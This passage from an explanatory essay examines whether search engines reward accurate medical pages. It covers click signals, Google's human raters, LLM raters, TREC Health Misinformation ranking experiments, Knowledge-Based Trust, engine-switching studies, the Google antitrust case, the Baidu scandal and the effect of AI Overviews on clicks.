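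The second figure is a point in favour of user feedback. People blocked sites deliberately, probably after a disappointing visit, so a block can express a judgement that their original click did not. However, people can recognise a thin, repetitive article without knowing whether its claims are true. Neither figure measures accuracy. The 84% suggests that Google and these users disliked the same sites, and the 11.8% measures how many queries changed.

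Google made further changes in 2017 after reports that its top link for the query "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier, Nayak recalled in the call with the antitrust expert. Google responded by making reliable results appear first, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes. Nayak contrasted this query with "Michael Jordan", where varied results are helpful because the searcher may want the basketball player or someone else with that name. Variety is not helpful when it presents the denial of a historical fact as one of several reasonable answers.

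Clicks may have been a poor guide here because few people type such a query, and those who do may be more open to denial than the general public. In April 2017, Google said that about 0.25% of its daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. It gave raters more detailed examples of such pages, including hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories, and adjusted its ranking signals to favour more authoritative pages. The 0.25% figure predates these changes and doesn't measure their effect.

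Google intervened in 2011 and 2017 because its existing signals, including clicks, had allowed bad pages to rank well. This suggests that searchers' behaviour isn't enough to push such pages down the rankings. But the two cases don't show that behaviour always favours bad pages, since Google had no reason to announce a special change for the many queries on which clicks worked well.

### What raters miss

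Raters can check a site's reputation much more easily than the truth of its claims. Google's guidelines give the Cleveland Clinic as an example of a site with a positive reputation. Wikipedia and reputable news articles rank it among the best hospitals in the United States, and Google concludes that users "can trust medical information on this website". This rule is reasonable for a rater with little time, but the subtitle of the clinic's article on cinnamon is more hopeful than the text, and a rater who trusts the site has little reason to compare them. In Hashavit and colleagues' experiment, participants often drew the wrong conclusion about a treatment from sites that would pass the same reputation test.

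Raters also don't need to be experts. Google asks them to have experience using the web as an ordinary person, knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. Google acknowledged in documents from 2018 and 2021, summarised by Search Engine Land, that raters may not understand technical queries. In a few minutes, a rater can find out that a hospital is famous but can't assess the quality of ten clinical trials.

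As with clicks, collecting more grades would reduce the effect of careless mistakes but not of errors that most raters share, such as those caused by an instruction to trust a well-known site.

The guidelines are also weakest where the evidence is uncertain. Google has a clear rule for harmful claims that contradict expert consensus, but many questions about treatments have no such consensus. A page about one of these questions can mislead people by sounding more confident than the trials justify. Unless the claim could also do serious harm, a rater might treat it as reasonably debatable and not lower the page's rating.

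Raters may also misjudge what searchers want. Nayak said that raters "can only hope to guess" a searcher's intention. According to the internal documents, raters can't accurately judge popularity and sometimes give too little credit to recent pages when the searcher needs current information. Clicks have an advantage on all of these points because they come from the people who typed the query.

Google considers the ratings good enough to rely on. Nayak called the IS score "an approximation of user utility" and said that it correlates well with helpfulness to users in general, though not necessarily to each individual. This is a company executive's testimony, and Search Engine Land reports no figure for the correlation. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the score tracks helpfulness, which can differ from accuracy. Raters bring accuracy into the score when they mark down false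 pages, but Google would need to compare their grades with medical evidence to find out how often they do this.

### Language models as raters

Search companies can now give some of this work to language models. Microsoft researchers Thomas, Spielman and colleagues describe how Bing has done so in *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024). They collected careful feedback from real searchers about which results were useful, then wrote instructions that led a model to label results in agreement with that feedback. The model's labels matched the feedback better than those of outside workers, cost a fraction as much, and helped train better rankings. However, the model's accuracy changed even when the researchers only paraphrased the instructions.

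This method addresses one of the main weaknesses of human raters, who have to guess what someone else wanted. It doesn't solve the problem of false claims that searchers find useful. If someone with diabetes labels the supplement shop's page as helpful, a model that gives the same label counts as more accurate.

A model trained on raters' grades learns to match those grades. According to an internal document about DeepRank, the model seemed able to learn the common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not the vast knowledge of the world needed to capture users' preferences completely. Such a model may be faster and more consistent than the raters, but it may also learn to trust famous sites as readily as they do.

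Google still writes its public guidelines for human raters, though it may also use models for some of the grading. In September 2025 it added examples of how to rate AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, and called the revision minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. That edition was still current in April 2026, when *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a review by the marketing blog TheGuideX, again put the number of human raters at about 16,000.

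Language models could make checks that human raters don't have time for. A model can read a Cochrane review in seconds and compare it with every claim on a page. No company could afford to pay thousands of people to do that for each result. Whether this makes the grades more accurate depends on what engineers check them against. They can use data they already collect to tune a model to agree with searchers or existing raters, but to test whether it recognises correct medical claims, they need answers from people who have examined the evidence.

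## Ranking experiments that score correctness directly

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested search systems in TREC's Health Misinformation Track, using a score that penalized systems for returning false pages. TREC is an evaluation series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research teams receive the same queries and documents and submit rankings, and assessors judge documents from near the top of those rankings. In this track, teams had to rank correct pages high and keep incorrect ones out.

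*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes the track's third edition. Teams searched more than a billion English web pages from April 2019. The organisers wrote 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and chose each answer based on a source they considered credible. For the burn question, they relied on a page from UW Health, an American hospital group, and labelled ice unhelpful. The treatments were split evenly between helpful and unhelpful.

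Assessors recorded how useful and credible each page was, and whether it supported the treatment, advised against it or did neither. The organisers then compared the page's position with their own answer, and counted the page as correct if it supported a helpful treatment or advised against an unhelpful one. Assessors did not judge correctness themselves, so they could label pages about burns without knowing whether ice helps.

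The organisers combined the labels into a scale from 12, for a very useful, correct page of excellent credibility, to −3, for an incorrect page of excellent credibility. They preferred useless pages, which scored 0, to incorrect ones, and treated incorrect pages from highly credible sources as the most harmful.

### Comparing a ranking with two ideal lists

For each question, the scale produces an ideal list of helpful pages, best first, and an ideal list of harmful pages, most harmful first. A measure called compatibility says how closely a system's ranking resembles each list. The main score is the difference:

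score = compatibility with the helpful list − compatibility with the harmful list

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a system returns these five invented pages for the burn question:

- A, a home-remedies blog that recommends ice (incorrect, low credibility);
- B, a hospital page that warns against ice (correct, excellent credibility);
- C, a page about ice packs for sprains (not useful);
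- D, a first-aid site that warns against ice (correct, good credibility);
- E, a health magazine that recommends ice (incorrect, good credibility).

The ideal helpful list is B, D and the ideal harmful list is E, A. At each depth k, we count the pages that appear in both the system's top k and the ideal list's top k, then divide that count by k.

| Depth | Overlap with helpful list | Overlap with harmful list |
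|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Total | 1.73 | 1.48 |

A ranking that began with the ideal list would total 3.57, so helpful compatibility is 1.73 / 3.57 = 0.49, harmful compatibility is 1.48 / 3.57 = 0.42, and the score is 0.07. If the system reorders the same pages as B, D, C, A, E, helpful compatibility rises to 1.00, harmful compatibility falls to 0.18, and the score becomes 0.82. Both orders have useful pages in places 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a measure of relevance that rated those four pages equally useful would give both orders the same score.

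Real scores are much lower, because a system has to find the best pages among a billion. A score close to zero can also mean that the system found neither helpful nor harmful information. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), a report from one of the teams, gives this explanation for a run that scored −0.016, with a helpful compatibility of only 0.006.

### Rankers trained on relevance alone

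A team from the University of Waterloo entered the track in 2020, 2021 and 2022 with monoT5, a language model that reordered the pages BM25 word matching had found. The model was trained to recognise relevant text using about 500,000 pairs of queries and passages from Bing results.

In 2021, monoT5 raised helpful compatibility from 0.130 to 0.195, but it also raised harmful compatibility from 0.123 to 0.153. In 2022, helpful compatibility rose by 47% and harmful compatibility by 31%. In the 2020 edition, which used news articles and questions about Covid-19, harmful compatibility fell slightly. Relevance training therefore helped overall, but in two of three years it also promoted harmful pages. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, attribute the problem to training data that consists mainly of credible information.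 A model trained on such data has few examples from which to learn to reject a false page that fits the query.

Restricting the search to credible sources helped somewhat. Another Waterloo team ran BM25 on a set of pages meant to contain credible health documents, which raised helpful compatibility from 0.122 to 0.164 and lowered harmful compatibility from 0.144 to 0.123. Selecting pages this way resembles the use of authority scores in commercial engines, and it left plenty of harmful material in the results.

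### Giving the ranker the answer

The monoT5 team got much better results by giving its system the answer. One of its two methods was to reword the question as a statement of the answer, so that "Should I apply ice to a burn?" might become "You should not apply ice to a burn", and use monoT5 to find pages that matched that statement.

The second was Vera, a model that estimates whether a page supports or rejects a treatment. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, in *H2oloo at TREC 2020*, trained an early version on the assessors' labels from 2019. In the later version, Vera produces a probability t that the page says "yes" and a probability f that it says "no". If the correct answer is "no", the page's final score is

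λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (f − t)

where λ sets the weight of relevance. If the correct answer is "yes", the last term becomes t − f. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the blog recommending ice has a relevance of 0.9, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Its final score is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. A hospital page with a relevance of 0.8, t = 0.05 and f = 0.85 gets 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 and moves above it.

The table shows helpful compatibility, harmful compatibility and the difference between them as the team added each step. The organisers supplied the answers in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 they withheld the answers, and the team used predictions from the language model GPT-3 instead.

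| System | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.368 / 0.120 / 0.248 | 0.130 / 0.123 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.149 / 0.044 |
| With monoT5 | 0.440 / 0.113 / 0.327 | 0.195 / 0.153 / 0.043 | 0.284 / 0.194 / 0.090 |
| With the answer in the query | 0.511 / 0.075 / 0.436 | 0.267 / 0.093 / 0.174 | 0.328 / 0.126 / 0.201 |
| With the stance model as well | 0.490 / 0.016 / 0.474 | 0.297 / 0.038 / 0.259 | 0.339 / 0.117 / 0.222 |

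Scores can be compared within a year but not between years, because the questions and documents changed. *Vera* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's best run in 2020 beat the second-best by 68% on the main measure. In 2021, Vera scored 0.259, compared with 0.208 for a run for which people had searched interactively for correct pages, although those people had not tried to order the pages by credibility. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) reports that a different approach, reordering results by a misinformation score, also moved harmful documents towards the end of the list.

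### Better labels or better models?

Putting the answer in the query produced the largest gain every year, between 0.11 and 0.13. The relevance model added 0.04 to 0.08, and the stance model 0.02 to 0.09. The smallest of these gains could be due to chance, since the scores are based on only 32 questions in 2021 and 37 in 2022.

The quality of the answers also mattered in 2022. When Pradeep and Lin later replaced GPT-3's predictions with the organisers' answers and kept the ranking method the same, the score rose from 0.222 to 0.281. This final system scored 0.236 higher than word matching. About 72% of that gain came from adding answers and then making them more accurate, 19% from the relevance model and 9% from Vera.

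These shares depend on the order in which the team added the steps, and labels and models also depend on each other. A ranker that only matches words can make little use of a correct answer. Vera learned from the 2019 judgements, and the results don't separate the value of that training data from the value of the model's design. But the pattern is consistent across three years. The relevance model could already distinguish opposing pages fairly well, but it lacked information about which side to prefer.

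The team's most revealing test was to reverse GPT-3's answers. Clarke, Maistro and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* that this lowered one Vera system's score from 0.224 to −0.139, well below the score for word matching. In NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results*, a Vera system with GPT-3's original answers returned 64% correct and 15% incorrect pages in its top ten, while a similar system with reversed answers returned 34% and 31%. A standard usefulness score, which ignores correctness, fell only from 0.73 to 0.69.

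None of these experiments measured what searchers concluded from the new rankings. Searchers probably would have benefited, since the balance of correct and incorrect results had a large effect in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment.

### Scoring websites by their facts

Google researchers had already tried to score accuracy for whole websites. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct. The researchers' software extracted 2.8 billion statements, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion pages.

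No database could confirm all of these statements, so the researchers estimated the truth of the facts and the accuracy of the sites together:

1. Assume that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each fact, work out how probable each stated value is, giving accurate sites more weight.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its statements.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

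Suppose two sites give Obama's nationality as American and one gives it as Kenyan, and there are ten possible wrong values. In the simplest version of the model, each statement from a site with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds of its value by 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. "American" gets a probability of about 97% and "Kenyan" about 2%, so the model lowers its estimate of the third site's accuracy and gives that site less weight in the next round. The full model also estimates whether the software misread a page, because such mistakes were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

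The researchers compared the accuracy scores with PageRank's link-based ratings and found almost no relationship. They manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

Here too, using outside answers helped more than improving the model. Separating the software's mistakes from the sites' reduced the average squared error in judging facts from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting from facts in Freebase, a public database, instead of assuming 80% accuracy everywhere reduced it further, to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, so the second reduction probably overstates the benefit for facts that no database contains.

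Dong and colleagues present the score as a possible addition to signals such as PageRank, and do not report that Google Search used it. The score covered only 5.6 million of 26 million websites because the software could not extract enough facts from the rest. The method is also better suited to facts such as a person's nationality than to whether a treatment works. Without an outside source of correct answers, it starts from what most sites say, and most pages about a treatment say that it works. Sites that copy each other also make a claim look more widely supported than it is, a problem the researchers left for future work.

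### Who supplies the answer, and for how long

A search engine that knew the correct answer to a question could simply display it, but it would still need to rank pages for people who want an explanation. The cost of obtaining answers to millions of questions is a serious objection to a ranking system that needs them in advance. TREC (2022) addressed this objection by withholding the answers and asking teams to predict them. GPT-3 got 43 of 50 right, and a person who pasted each question into Google and took an average of 28 seconds to decide got 42. In later tests by Pradeep and Lin, GPT-4 got 47 right when it reasoned before answering, at a cost of at most three cents a question. The ranking based on its answers scored 0.264, close to the 0.281 scored using the organisers' answers.

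Predicting the answer from the search results was much less accurate. Vera averaged its predictions from the top 50 pages and got 34 answers right, but it answered "yes" to 48% of the questions whose answer was "no". This is the same skew towards "yes" that misled searchers. GPT-3 and GPT-4 avoided most of it on these questions, but the organisers had chosen questions that they could answer with a plain "yes" or "no".

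Many medical questions don't have such an answer. If the organisers had included a question about cinnamon and diabetes with the answer "no", the NCCIH fact sheet that calls the benefit "unclear" would have counted as neutral and scored at most 6 on the 2021 scale, while an anonymous page that flatly called cinnamon useless could have scored 8. A third category for inconclusive evidence, like the one Hashavit and colleagues used, would fix this case, but it would cause more disputes about which questions belong in it.

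Medical evidence also changes, and a system with an outdated answer would rank pages reporting the new findings lower. Once someone notices the error, it is easy to correct in Vera because the answer is separate from the model. The test with reversed answers showed that changing "yes" to "no" reverses the preference without retraining. Noticing the error is harder and requires people or software to keep reviewing the evidence.

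Ranking by correctness also requires someone to decide what is correct. The track's organisers described their answers as their "best understanding of current medical practice" and warned people not to base medical decisions on them. To decide whether WD-40, a spray lubricant, relieves arthritis, they used the product's own UK website, which is a reasonable source for a "no". But a commercial engine that followed one organisation's view on every treatment would have great power over what people read, and any mistake would affect every page on the subject at once.

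Engines make such decisions even when they leave correctness out of the score. Google already chooses which sites to trust and tells raters to follow expert consensus. An explicit answer with a link to its evidence at least gives critics something specific to challenge, unlike a weight inside a ranking formula. For critics to do this, the engine would have to publish its answers, as TREC did after each evaluation.

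## Whether searchers left engines that gave worse results

Searchers can also reward accuracy by leaving an engine that gives them bad results. Unlike a click or a long visit, this choice can reflect what a searcher learns months after a search, such as that a remedy she read about didn't work. But to switch for that reason, she has to blame the engine for the failure and believe that another one would have done better.

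### Why people switch

Most research on switching looks at people who change engines partway through a search to continue the same task, and who may well return to their usual engine the next day. *Characterizing And Predicting Search Engine Switching Behavior* (White and Dumais, 2009) combined search logs with a survey and linked switching to dissatisfaction with the results, a wish to verify information or cover a topic more broadly, and preferences between engines. *Why Searchers Switch* (Guo, White and colleagues, 2011) studied people's reasons at the time of the switch and found that some switches were accidental. It attributed 57% of switches to poor results and 26% to a wish to verify an answer or find more information, according to *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction* (Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Yandex.

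The 57% is a share of switches, so it doesn't measure how often poor results make people switch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 searches disappoint the searcher and 20 of the 1,000 end in a switch. If poor results caused 57% of the switches, about 11 of the 200 disappointing searches led to a switch, and in the other 189 the searcher stayed. Arkhipova and colleagues note that a considerable share of people never use more than one engine.

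Switching to verify an answer is the kind of switching most relevant to accuracy, since a second engine may show the searcher that the first was wrong. The company running the first engine can't learn this from the switch alone, because the switch looks the same whether the second engine confirms the answer or contradicts it. Searchers who believe a false answer also have little reason to check it.

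### Turning switches into a quality measure

A search engine can tell that someone has switched to another engine only if that person uses its own browser or toolbar. Arkhipova and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict switches by everyone else. They converted 224,000 search sessions, from 88,000 Yandex users who had switched at least once, into strings of letters. Each letter stood for an action, such as a click followed by less than 10 seconds on the page, a click followed by at least a minute, or a skipped result. The model used sequences that often occurred in sessions with a switch, along with the wording of the queries and the number of times the person had searched that day.

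Given one session in which the searcher switched engines and one in which they didn't, a model with all the features the researchers tried would give the first a higher probability of switching about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all sessions in an A/B test and called the result pSwitch. They took a higher average for one version of the engine as a sign that it served people worse.

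They tried pSwitch on eight changes to Yandex that experts had labelled as improvements or degradations. One change deliberately restored a year-old ranking algorithm.

| Measure | Changes it judged correctly | Changes it judged the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted switching (pSwitch) | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Share of searches abandoned | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| Sessions per user | 2 of 8 | 0 |
| Time to first click | 1 of 8 | 2 |

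In the remaining cases, the measures found no significant difference. Sessions per user, which Bing had adopted to track loyalty, didn't detect the change when Yandex tested a year-old version of its ranking algorithm, although predicted switching did. If people came back less often, the test was too small or too short to show it.

Eight changes are too few to rank the measures with confidence, and the result depended on how the researchers built the model. Another version of the model, which counted clicks on ads and special result boxes separately, classed an improvement to those boxes as a degradation because the change altered how people clicked on them, whether or not they were satisfied. The test also did not assess accuracy, since the researchers compared the measures with experts' judgments of whether each change would improve people's experience.

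### What the antitrust case found about quality

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, alleging that it had protected its position with contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. Google spends about $26 billion a year on these contracts. It has long argued that people use its search engine because it is better, and that competition is "only a click away", as its co-founder Larry Page put it in 2012.

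In August 2024, the court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. The court also accepted much of Google's case on quality, calling Google "the industry's highest quality search engine", but found that default positions gave it a further advantage. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing had about 80% of searches, far above its share elsewhere. Some Edge users may have chosen the browser because they like Microsoft's products, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

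The two sides also disagreed about why Google's results were better than Bing's. One side argued that Google's larger audience was part of the reason, because an engine with more users collects more clicks, which can improve its results and attract more users. Google argued that additional data brings only modest improvements.

The court also considered a 2020 internal Google study of what would happen if the company made its search results worse. The court wrote that "a significant quality depreciation by Google" would not bring "a significant loss of revenues" (quoted in Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*). It treated this as a sign of monopoly power, much like the ability to raise prices without losing customers.

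This is strong evidence that Google had little short-term financial reason to fear a decline in quality, but weaker evidence that users wouldn't notice or leave. Bing's revenue rose when the bug made its results worse, so a study of revenue could miss dissatisfaction that would later drive users away.

### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott and colleagues tested why people stay with Google. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States through Prolific, an online survey service, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches.

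The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments:

- The first group chose a default engine and received detailed instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing.
- The second was offered money to switch engines for 14 days, usually $10, and then made a free choice. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched to Bing, and 33% of those kept it when the payments ended.
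- The third was offered $10 to switch for two days, with no instructions afterwards. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Among those who did, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

Comparing the first two groups shows that two weeks of using Bing increased the share choosing it about sixteenfold. Of the people who hadn't tried it, 1.2% chose Bing, compared with about 19% (33% of 58%) of everyone who was offered $10 to use it. The fair comparison is with everyone who received the offer, because people who accept the money probably mind Bing less than people who refuse, so the 33% overstates how many Google users in general would stay.

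People who had tried Bing also rated its quality higher, by 0.6 standard deviations. In an exit survey, 66% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Familiarity makes the 66% figure harder to interpret, because people who are used to the layout of Bing's pages may prefer it without having learned anything about its results.

In the third group, 38% of those still using Bing at the end said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. A default can therefore keep people on an engine they like less, even when changing it takes only a minute or two. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, and that the effort of switching hardly matters for the rest.

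Many people's preferences were weak. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% for the two weeks. Even $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter strongly preferred Google. In the researchers' model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it.

#### When the results got worse

The experiment also tested whether people leave an engine when its results get worse. For some of the Google users offered $10, the browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page, much as Joachims and colleagues had done with Google's results at Cornell. These participants rated Bing significantly lower for relevance and overall quality, so they noticed the change or at least its effects.

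Few participants left Bing because of the worse results. Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower among them than among participants who saw the normal order. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2 (95% confidence interval). The payment may have kept some people on Bing for the first two weeks. The result rules out a mass departure, but not a loss large enough to matter to a company.

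Reversing the results makes the best ones harder to find, and people can feel that within a few searches. An engine that returned equally relevant pages with more false claims would give them much less reason to leave. Suppose that in one year 10% of an engine's users get a wrong answer about a treatment and a tenth of them find out. If 66% of those are attentive enough to change engines, and half of the attentive ones expect a rival to do better, the engine loses

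0.10 × 0.10 × 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33%

of its users. All of these numbers except the 66% are invented. The engine would probably lose fewer people in practice, because someone who discovers the error may blame the website or the seller instead of the engine that listed it.

#### How far the experiment carries

The participants were more educated, richer and more often white than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to a $10 offer. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing engines could be harder on a phone. The results for Bing users are especially uncertain. Allcott and colleagues report that 14% of them moved to Google when asked to choose, but fewer than 100 participants mainly used an engine other than Google, and the researchers divided those participants among several groups.

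Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, one had done litigation consulting for Google, and Bing supplied data for part of the analysis. But an independent study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which Allcott and colleagues cite, also found that simply asking people to choose a search engine had small effects. It examined the choice screen that European regulators required.

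### Would sharing Google's data help its rivals?

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice screen. It allowed Google to keep paying for default positions, but not under exclusive contracts. It also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its records of how users interact with results. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal. The government filed its own appeal in February.

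Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate what such data would be worth. They measured how often people clicked a result on queries that were new to Bing, and how this changed as Bing collected more data. The relationship was roughly

click rate = a + b × log(number of queries collected)

so each doubling of the data adds the same amount. Going from one million queries to two million helps as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one more click in every 77 searches. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions.

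In their model, data sharing barely affects the engines' market shares because it improves Bing's results only slightly and users respond weakly to such improvements. The estimate also measures relevance by clicks. If Google's users, like Bing's, prefer pages that say a treatment works, sharing their click data would pass that preference on to Google's rivals.

### Did Google win on quality or through defaults?

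The experiment suggests that most of Google's lead comes from people preferring it, and a smaller but substantial part from inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing. Allcott and colleagues simulated a market in which everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good each engine was. Bing's share of US desktop searches rose from 11% to 24%. The model includes only two engines, so Google would keep the other 76%.

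Defaults matter in this account mainly because they keep people from trying the alternative. A choice screen on Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, since most people who have never used Bing would still choose Google. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but it would also leave many people with an engine they like less and cost users an estimated $73 each per year. The researchers suggest starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later. In their simulation, this reduces Google's share by 15 points and leaves users about as well off as before.

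People's preference for Google doesn't prove that its answers were more accurate than Bing's, though they may well have been. In the model, quality is whatever makes people want to use an engine, which could include speed, layout or habit. The court judged search quality in general, and Google's main measure of that quality is based on raters' grades. None of these measures compares the engines' answers with medical evidence.

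Allcott and colleagues advise regulators to treat search engines as experience goods, meaning products whose quality people learn by using them. This description fits most uses of a search engine. In two weeks, people can learn whether an engine finds the right website or handles a misspelled name, but not whether the pages it returns about medical treatments are true.

### The Baidu scandal

Wei Zexi, the Chinese student who found a cancer treatment through Baidu, learned that it was unproven after a friend searched on Google. The friend's search served the same purpose as switching engines to verify an answer, but the family had already paid for the treatment. Few people in mainland China could compare the two engines, because Google had stopped running its search service there in 2010 and the authorities blocked access to its sites hosted abroad.

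Wei's death in April 2016 and the web post he left behind caused public outrage. In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other agencies investigated Baidu. They concluded that Baidu's paid listings had influenced Wei's choice of treatment. At the time, advertisers could buy a higher position by bidding more. The regulator told Baidu to stop ranking paid listings mainly by price, to label them clearly and to limit them to 30% of a results page. National rules that took effect in August required search engines to check the credentials of businesses that paid for listings.

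Ordinary usage signals would probably not have produced these changes. A hospital pays for each click on its ad whether or not the treatment works, and if a patient dies, the engine loses one user among hundreds of millions.

Public anger could force a change because it didn't depend on how many people had switched search engines. One well-documented case was enough, and the regulator could impose rules on every medical advertiser. A scandal can also draw on what people discover long after a search.

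But scandals are a slow and unreliable way to correct errors. China's state broadcaster reported in 2008 that Baidu was promoting unlicensed medical businesses, but medical advertising was still a large part of Baidu's business eight years later. Wei had spent a large sum at an identifiable hospital, understood what had gone wrong and described it in public. A journalist has nothing to investigate when someone wastes a little money on cinnamon capsules, or delays a visit to the doctor and never connects the delay with a page she read.

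Usage signals have the opposite strengths, since they can quickly reveal small failures that nobody would complain about. Neither method is likely to correct false answers that do moderate harm to people who never discover the cause. The changes the regulator demanded of Baidu also concerned paid listings, so they did little about ordinary pages that recommended the same treatment.

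## AI-written answers on search pages

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that now appear above the links on many results pages. Google's Gemini model retrieves web pages about the query and writes a few paragraphs from them, usually with links to some of those pages. Gemini therefore chooses and compares the sources before the searcher sees anything. If she asks whether cinnamon helps diabetes, she reads the conclusion Gemini reached by comparing the Cochrane review with the supplement shop's page.

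This could leave her better informed, since people who chose their own sources in Hashavit and colleagues' experiment got fewer than half of the treatment questions right. But the engine has less behaviour to learn from when people can read an answer, such as an overview, without clicking.

### Fewer clicks and similar satisfaction

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) compared searches from 2025 with and without an AI overview. People clicked a result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They very rarely clicked the sources cited in the overview, and they were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview. The comparison doesn't establish that overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them mainly for queries that lead to few clicks anyway.

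Agarwal and Sen's randomised study of 1,065 people, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, participants installed a browser extension that hid the overviews from one group for two weeks in early 2026. More than 95% of that group noticed no change. Queries that triggered an overview made up 42% of the total. On those queries, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Overviews cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click from 54% to 72%. Seyfferth (2026), in *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks*, reports a later estimate of 39.8% for the reduction in clicks. Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no effect.

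Overviews did not improve people's ratings of their satisfaction, the quality of information or the ease of finding it. A single survey about two weeks of searching could miss a small change, but the ratings show no sign that people benefited from the overviews or noticed being misled by them. The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. That group clicked even less and was less satisfied, but more of its members dropped out or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

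Google disputes that websites are losing useful visits. Reid, its head of search, has said that overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone finds a fact and leaves, and that total clicks to websites are "relatively stable". Google has published no data to support either claim, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web*.

If overviews mainly removed short visits, the remaining visits should be longer on average. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that an update to the experiment found no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on site or returns to search. This counts against Reid's explanation, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

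Her claim about total clicks is harder for outsiders to test. The audience-research company SparkToro found that 32% of US searches led to a click in the first four months of 2026, compared with 41% in 2024. For the number of searches with a click to stay the same, people would have had to search about 28% more (41 / 32 = 1.28). SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges" because the two figures come from different panels of users. Links inside AI features don't seem to make up for the loss. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites in which people clicked those links less than half as often as ordinary results.

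In late 2024, the Washington Post tested an AI answer above the results of its own site search, with links to as many as five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), which analyses 37,561 Post readers, concludes that the feature made their collective attention more diverse. However, all the articles came from one newspaper, so readers didn't have to choose between reliable and unreliable publishers.

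### Estimating success without clicks

Search engines have to decide which searches without a click succeeded, known as good abandonments, and which failed. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a measure called SSR, which counts successful clicks and searches without a click that a model predicts ended well, and compares it with sessions per user in 12 randomised experiments.

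The new measure can lead to the opposite conclusion about whether a change helped. In one experiment with a new ranking model, click measures improved but predicted good abandonment declined. In another, an older click measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved, and people's longer-term use of the engine did not contradict the improvement. The researchers warn that agreement between SSR and sessions per user would not prove that either measures satisfaction. SSR also relies on predicting whether people were satisfied when they gave no explicit feedback, so its value depends on how well their behaviour indicates what they thought.

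### What the SearchLog26 data recorded

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested this by asking users directly. The researchers, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, built a dataset called SearchLog26 from the logs of a commercial search engine that they don't name. It contains 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users. For each query, the engine recorded

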